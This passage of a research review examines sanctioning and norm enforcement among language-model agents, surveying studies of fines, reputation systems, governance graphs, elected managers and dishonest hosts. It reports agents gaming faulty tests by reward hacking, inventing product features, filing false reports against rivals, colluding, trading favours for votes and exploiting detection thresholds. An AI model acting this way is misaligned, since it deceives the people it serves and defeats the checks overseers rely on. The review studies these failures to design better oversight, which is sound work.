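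Compensation did not cover the victim's whole loss. In the standard version, a transfer of 5 points leaves both players with a penalty of 5, but it would take 8 points to reduce the victim's penalty from 10 to the 2 it would have had under mutual cooperation. Even so, every compensated victim in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini groups cooperated. The Gemini group is the more useful comparison because 22 of its offenders apologised without paying, and their victims often defected. The GPT-5.5 group had only one such case.

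Claude showed the reverse pattern. Both agents cooperated in 3 of the 14 cases with compensation and in 9 of the 16 with an apology alone. Because the agents chose when to compensate, these comparisons don't show what compensation caused. Assigning compensation at random would show its effect.

### Judging how severe a penalty should be

Few experiments directly test whether a language model prefers a proportionate penalty. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, designed one for models of the GPT-3 generation. They collected 388 short stories in which someone broke an agreement or harmed another person without justification. The model then chose between a punishment that was too harsh for the harm, one that was proportionate and one that was too lenient. Across the games they studied, larger models trained to follow instructions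 tended to choose more cooperative options. But picking one of three ready-made punishments is easier than deciding how much to fine someone in a game, where the model also has to consider the gain from the offence and the chance of retaliation.

Newer models may expect more punishment than people do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how observers would respond to 450 everyday norm violations. People expected observers to do nothing 22% of the time when the offender was family or a close friend, 38% when the offender was an acquaintance and 60% when the offender was a stranger. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, too often predicted a sanction where people expected inaction.

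When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip towards direct confrontation, while people continued to prefer restraint. In Athens, too, most subway passengers did nothing about strangers who broke a norm. The models were making judgements about people, and a model that expects others to punish might not punish anyone itself. But if it acted on the same judgements, it could punish where people would think it had no standing to.

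### Why rejection did not stop cheating

A group can also enforce a norm by rejecting work that breaks it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that rejection did surprisingly little to stop programming agents from copying a teammate's offence. Each agent received a problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could submit honest code, report the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in the team's record.

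Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat was almost always labelled as rejected. In another test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Neither the reviewer nor the audit note brought cheating down to the level of agents working alone.

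One reason is that rejected cheating code still shows other agents how to pass the test. Another is that honest agents could lose as much from rejection as cheating ones, since correct code also failed the faulty test and was recorded as rejected in the basic version of the experiment. Vaid did not try a separate fine for cheating, so the experiment shows that disapproval without a penalty is weak but doesn't test whether punishment would work.

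Warnings worked better if they came early. One cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But if the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Stating the rule also raised contributions in Andrighetto and colleagues' human groups, though their players were not reading a record that contradicted the rule.

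Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two open models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

### Prompts, memorised experiments and short memories

A researcher can change the level of cooperation by telling agents what to aim for. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that contributions in a version of Fehr and Gächter's game were near zero when agents were instructed to maximise their final earnings. This instruction is a reasonable way to describe a selfish player, but the results are a poor guide to how the model would behave without the instruction.

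Prompt changes that give agents no new information can also affect how much they cooperate. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the public goods game, presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence raised another model's contributions by 21 points. Most models were less sensitive than this. Changes of form alone had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content, such as telling agents to be selfish.

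Models may also repeat the results of famous experiments they have read about. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people often reject offers below about a third. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused anything less. Of twelve models, only the one trained to reason used 40 as its minimum. Another rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as though it were following the usual human pattern. A third model accepted an offer of 10.

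An agent that fines a free rider might likewise be copying a well-known result without working out whether the fine is worthwhile. But memorised results can't fully explain how these agents play. If the agents had only reproduced Fehr and Gächter's findings, contributions would have fallen without fines and risen with them. In Bin Tareaf's and Teo's experiments, contributions mostly did neither.

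What agents learn during a game also depends on the text they can still read. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their shaper on its own successes and failures, but none of the experiments in this section trained a model this way. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Most of the increase in cheating therefore disappeared without the conversation, and good habits might disappear in the same way.

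Notes from earlier games can also mislead agents. Madmoun and Lahlou had another model summarise the lessons of several earlier games and gave these summaries to agents before a ten-round game with fines. The agents earned 27% less than agents with no earlier games, often because they had concluded from short games that betrayal was inevitable. Agents given neutral advice instead, such as to consider their options carefully, earned more than those with no earlier games.

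Feuds and graduated sanctions are particularly hard to study when agents see only a limited record of earlier rounds. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, agents saw only the previous five rounds, and the other players' labels changed every round. An agent therefore could not keep retaliating against a particular player or punish that player's third offence more heavily than the first.

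## Sanctioning systems designed for AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, players knew exactly what the others had done. A system that governs agents from different companies can't rely on such complete information, so it will miss some breaches and fine some agents that kept the rules.

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule. The system fines an agent that broke the rule with probability d and an agent that kept it with probability f. Breaking the rule raises the expected fine from fF to dF, where F is the size of the fine, so it stops paying when

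(d − f)F > g.

If d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, F must exceed g/0.7, or about 1.43g. An agent that always follows the rule then loses an average of 0.14g per round to mistaken fines. Both figures rise quickly as detection gets worse.

| Chance of fining a rule-breaker (d) | Chance of fining an innocent agent (f) | Fine needed | Average loss to an innocent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0g | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4g | 0.14g |
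| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5g | 0.25g |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5g | 0.5g |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 20g | 2g |

A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but it also takes more from agents fined by mistake. In the four-player public goods game, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding, and full cooperation leaves each player 12 tokens better off than no cooperation. If the chance of fining a free rider (d) is less than twice the chance of fining a contributor (f), a fine large enough to deter free riding costs each contributor more than 12 tokens on average, and the players would be better off without the norm. Better evidence reduces both the fine needed and the harm to innocent agents.

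*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm in a simulated marketplace where language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, merchants invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to be honest. The platform couldn't check the features and saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. A penalty proportional to all complaints cost honest sellers 9% of their sales, and three standard ways of turning complaints into a penalty cost them 4%. The paper's method, CARP, ignored complaints up to a level slightly above the normal rate of mistaken ones. Honest sellers lost no sales under CARP, but they lost 11% without this allowance.

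A calculating seller could also mislead about 2% of buyers while staying just within the allowance, or 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The method fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, that is, when d approaches f in the formula.

CARP penalised trusted sellers more heavily for the same excess of complaints, on the assumption that buyers check those sellers' claims less. A top-rated seller's penalty was 4.6 times that of a seller with the lowest rating. Graduated sanctions instead treat a clean record as a reason for leniency, which is safe only if a good reputation doesn't make breaches much harder to detect.

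Announcing an inadequate fine may be worse than announcing none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants under a rule that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command with no penalty, ten of the models always complied. When it added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve, and Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the saving, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless detection was certain. Some models apparently stopped treating the rule as a prohibition and weighed the fine against the saving instead.

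### Reports as a weapon against rivals

A system can get better evidence by letting agents report one another, but agents can also use reports to harm competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated settings. Marketing agents competed for the votes of social media users, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred, and fishing agents shared a lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and agents removed by the system earned nothing afterwards.

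Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning that they tended to break the norms. The researchers had trained some of them on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice. They prompted others to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or direct instructions to misuse reports.

At first, every report led to removal. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the trained misaligned agents filed many false reports against rivals without being trained or told to. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as norm-breakers. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a misaligned agent gains from stopping it. In a contest for votes, an agent gains from the removal of any rival.

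Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms across 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. In the table, a score of 1 means a mechanism distinguished norm-breakers from other agents no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Response to a report | Lowest score | Highest score | Times first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
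| Checked | Removes the accused if a small language model confirms the breach | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | As above, but removes the reporter if the check fails | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | Weighs the report by the reporter's record before checking | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

Backfire did best in five combinations, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to misuse reports. It removed false accusers quickly when there were many of them. But with the trained agents in the chatbot setting, it produced the lowest score of all. Backfire punished one rejected report as harshly as a long campaign of false ones, even though honest agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes.

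### Escalation by a common tally

EscRepVote calculates an agent's reputation from its record of reports. If v is the number of valid reports and n the number of false ones, the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + n)).

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, and a single report from an agent with a reputation of at least 2/3 triggers a check. Reports from agents with lower reputations trigger a check only when the reputations of several agents reporting the same target add up to 2/3. The table follows an agent that has already filed three valid reports.

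| False reports | All reports weigh the same (RepVote) | Each false report counts three times | Growing penalty (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The growing penalty makes it hard to offset lies with true reports. Under RepVote, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones and still have a reputation of 2/3. With a fixed weight of three it can include 42, and with the growing penalty only 9.

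It is less clear from the experiments whether escalation itself helps. EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations, but it both increases the penalty for repeated false reports and gives more weight to the first one. Ye and Steinhardt analysed a fixed weight of three mathematically but report no simulations with it, which would have isolated the effect of the growing penalty.

This kind of escalation differs from a feud, in which each side judges the other's last act for itself. Under EscRepVote, the same checker judges every agent, and an agent's penalty grows only through its own false reports. Suppose A falsely accuses B and loses reputation. If A takes revenge with another false accusation, A's reputation falls further and its next report carries less weight, while B's record stays the same. B has no reason to penalize A itself, because the checker has already done so.

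But the tally never fades, which is a problem for honest agents over long periods. An agent that is wrong in one report out of 20 would first fall below 2/3 at its 120th report and would soon stay there. The simulations were too short to reach that point. A tally that fades, as in Harré's model, would reduce the problem.

Ye and Steinhardt's system removed an agent after one confirmed breach of a norm, however small. Only false reporters faced a growing penalty. Ye and Steinhardt leave temporary suspension and other graded penalties to future research, so their results don't show whether punishment should be proportional to the original offence.

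### Peer fines, courts and regulators

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a wider range of systems in a barter market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods, which reduced its payoff by 1, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, the researchers added programs that always cheated, bringing the total number of these programs to 16. The table shows the average earnings of the honest agents.

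| System, in addition to messages | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator with a ladder of penalties | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
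| Peer fines | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed the trade over to it. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. That seems right for trades that a neutral program can carry out, but such a program can't make somebody work hard or tell the truth.

They attribute the failure of peer fines to second-order free riding. This could explain why fines didn't help, but not why agents earned 43% less with fines than without them. Most of that gap was already there in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived. The agents may have lost earnings by fining one another heavily, as each unit spent on a fine removed three from the target, or they may have traded less. Either way, the result fits Bin Tareaf's finding that the option to fine lowered contributions in several small models.

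The court fined a cheat that lost a case 5 units, however much it had taken. Each stolen unit was worth up to 3, so a cheat could gain 6 by taking two, more than the fine. Charging for each stolen unit would have removed that incentive. Victims had to pay 1 unit to file a complaint and risked losing 2 more if the court rejected it. Ng and Shen report that few cheats faced a complaint.

Ng and Shen ran each system only once, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. In a later test of the mediator, replacing the simple cheating programs with crude saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The saboteurs may have added useful trade, as Ng and Shen suggest, but chance could also produce a difference that large. The regulator's 7% advantage over messages alone is therefore weak evidence that it helps, but the large loss under peer fines is harder to attribute to chance.

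### Governance graphs

Ng and Shen adapted their regulator from the anti-collusion system in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could raise profits at buyers' expense by each specialising in one product. The system has a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and the permitted moves between statuses.

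1. A program checks the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product.
2. If the signs persist, a second program moves a firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines and finally to suspension. It can make only the moves listed in the file, and it records each one.
3. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Suspension stops the firm's production for several rounds.
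4. Warnings and suspensions expire. Two rounds of better conduct earn a credit that can lower a firm's fine by one level.
5. Each firm sees a notice with its status, the kinds of conduct under review and how to recover good standing.

To deter collusion, the designers require that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its expected size at least equal the gain from colluding. This is the earlier formula without mistaken fines. If detection is certain, a fine of 35% makes collusion unprofitable as long as colluding raises profits by less than 54%. If the program catches only half of the cases, that limit falls to about 21%.

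Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using three models alone and in pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt and 5.6% with the governance graph. The improvement appeared in all six combinations of models. The system imposed 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions, because the program required a persistent pattern before suspending a firm and blocked 244 requests.

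This is the strongest evidence that graduated penalties can change what language-model agents do, but it doesn't show that they work better than a flat fine. The designers varied fines and credits while choosing their settings but report no separate results for these features. The notices sent to firms included instructions to make both products, which may also explain part of the effect. The researchers measured success largely by the same signs of specialisation that triggered penalties, so firms might have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping total output low. The firms' combined profits fell by 16%, but an unknown part of that fall came from the fines themselves.

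### Managers elected by the group

Another option is to give one agent the power to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents playing a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A manager saw all contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines, with each token spent removing three from the fined player. A player gained 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so the manager had to spend 5 tokens to deter this. The manager could therefore deter at most two complete free riders per round.

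The share of decisions in which Grok 3 contributed anything rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this increase to enforcement, but in this comparison only agents in the groups with managers could exchange messages. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok 3's share from 4.5% to 95%, so most of the improvement may come from communication, as it did in several human experiments.

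Groups that mixed different models and could always send messages allow a fairer comparison. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and by half a point in the one mixture without it. A manager therefore seems useful mainly when a group contains persistent defectors.

The managers paid for fines out of their own earnings, so the problem of second-order free riding falls on one agent. A salary of 5 tokens a round would cover one deterrent fine, but it also made the office worth having. The number of models that privately offered favours for votes rose from two of six without a salary to five with one. Voters rarely removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model re-elected their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48. These figures come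 from about five trials per condition, and the researchers don't report how much the trials varied.

### Persistent offenders and dishonest hosts

Some agents don't respond to penalties. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten Grok agents in a simulated town where they could steal, hit or intimidate others and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes from anywhere. In one set of runs, reports succeeded only as often as police cases do in New South Wales. In another, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report.

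One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The sanctions were too small. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report of it was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points, even if every report was proven. The penalty would have had to exceed 240 points to make intimidation unprofitable.

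A larger penalty might still have failed to deter Anchor, which was told to create conflict and treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that punishment can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has something at stake. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it wasn't. That is some evidence of deterrence, although their prompts also told them how likely proof was.

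The same researchers tested what happens when the authority is dishonest. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the system and judged all reports. When the host was honest, the system blocked every attempted crime. When the host cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation kept and checked its own copy of the record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

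The last result follows from the rules, which bar an organisation from deciding cases about its own agents or convicting an agent alone. Two dishonest organisations could still convict an innocent agent of the third by agreeing to confirm a false report. The researchers also designed the record system they were testing, though they published their plans and data. The most important finding about punishment is that a dishonest judge did a lot of damage with the same penalties that worked well under an honest one.

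### Features that might prevent feuds

Designers could try to prevent feuds by limiting the size of penalties, letting them expire, explaining them, allowing appeals or forbidding retaliation against a lawful penalty. Most of these ideas have little direct evidence from AI agents.

A cap limits the damage from each exchange, but nobody has compared capped and uncapped penalties among AI agents. Fines were capped in the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, and people still started about one feud per group in each game. A cap that is too low also fails to deter offenders. If the cap is twice the gain from an offence and 10% of innocent agents receive fines, the system has to catch more than 60% of offenders to make offending unprofitable.

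Evidence on letting penalties expire is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, merchants' reputation scores recovered over time. Merchants became more honest after their scores fell, helped by a note described below, but started inventing features again when the scores recovered. These relapses largely stopped when the note stayed in the merchants' prompts. This suggests letting a penalty expire but keeping a reminder of it, so that an agent can regain its standing and still remember how it lost it.

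Explanations seem more important for language models than for simpler learners. The penalty alone barely affected Yang and colleagues' merchants, but they changed their behaviour when a fall in their score came with a note to reconsider what might have caused it. The penalty and note together reduced the rate of invented features by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a generic note given at the same moments without a penalty. The note didn't name the offence, so the result shows the value of prompting an agent to look for a cause, not of telling it the cause.

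Seyedin and colleagues provide weaker evidence. When managers punished anonymously and gave no reason, three models that had kept all their promises under open punishment broke 2% to 4% of them. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. The anonymous version also hid punishments from the rest of the group, so the missing reason may not have caused the change. Neither study measured revenge. The best evidence that explanations might reduce it is still Andrighetto and colleagues' human experiment with messages, and even there the effect on counter-punishment was uncertain.

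None of these studies tested appeals. Ye and Steinhardt's checker reviewed reports before removal, which improved on the naive system in 11 of 12 combinations and matched it in the other. But an agent couldn't challenge the decision afterwards. In the formula, an appeal that overturned half of the mistaken fines and none of the correct ones would lower f from 0.1 to 0.05. With d at 0.8, the fine needed would drop from 1.43g to 1.33g, and the average loss to an innocent agent would drop from 0.14g to 0.07g. The appeal would have to go to someone other than the original judge, because the cheating host would have confirmed its own false convictions.

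A ban on retaliation has the best theoretical support, because contrite players end a conflict by accepting a deserved penalty. The town simulation also shows the need for one: in the runs with easy reporting, sanctioned agents went on to commit 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. But no experiment has compared the same system with and without such a ban. An offender could also easily abuse a simple ban by reporting its victim first and then claiming protection from the victim's complaint. It would be safer to let agents file complaints at any time and forbid them only from imposing penalties themselves.

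### Enforcing a bad norm

All these features make enforcement more orderly, but they don't ensure that the norm is worth enforcing. Ye and Steinhardt adapted their norms from company policies and a United Nations fishing code, took them as given, and measured success against a language model's judgement of when they were broken. An agent that broke a harmful rule for good reasons would have counted as a norm-breaker, and a mechanism that removed that agent would have scored well.

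A governance graph could protect a cartel as easily as it could prevent one. If its program flagged firms that produced too much instead of firms that divided the market, the same warnings, fines and credits would punish competition. The deterrence condition would be the same, except that g would be the profit from undercutting the cartel. Pricing algorithms can already keep prices high without such a system, and a public schedule of escalating penalties would make collusion easier to learn and more tolerant of mistakes.

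A good norm can also become harmful when circumstances change. The agents in Niranjani and colleagues' study kept enforcing contributions after contributions had begun to destroy value. Regular votes might guard against this, but the entrenched managers in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment suggest that language-model agents may not use votes to remove those in charge. Another option is for rules to expire unless the group renews them, so that nobody has to challenge a rule to end it, though none of these studies tried this.
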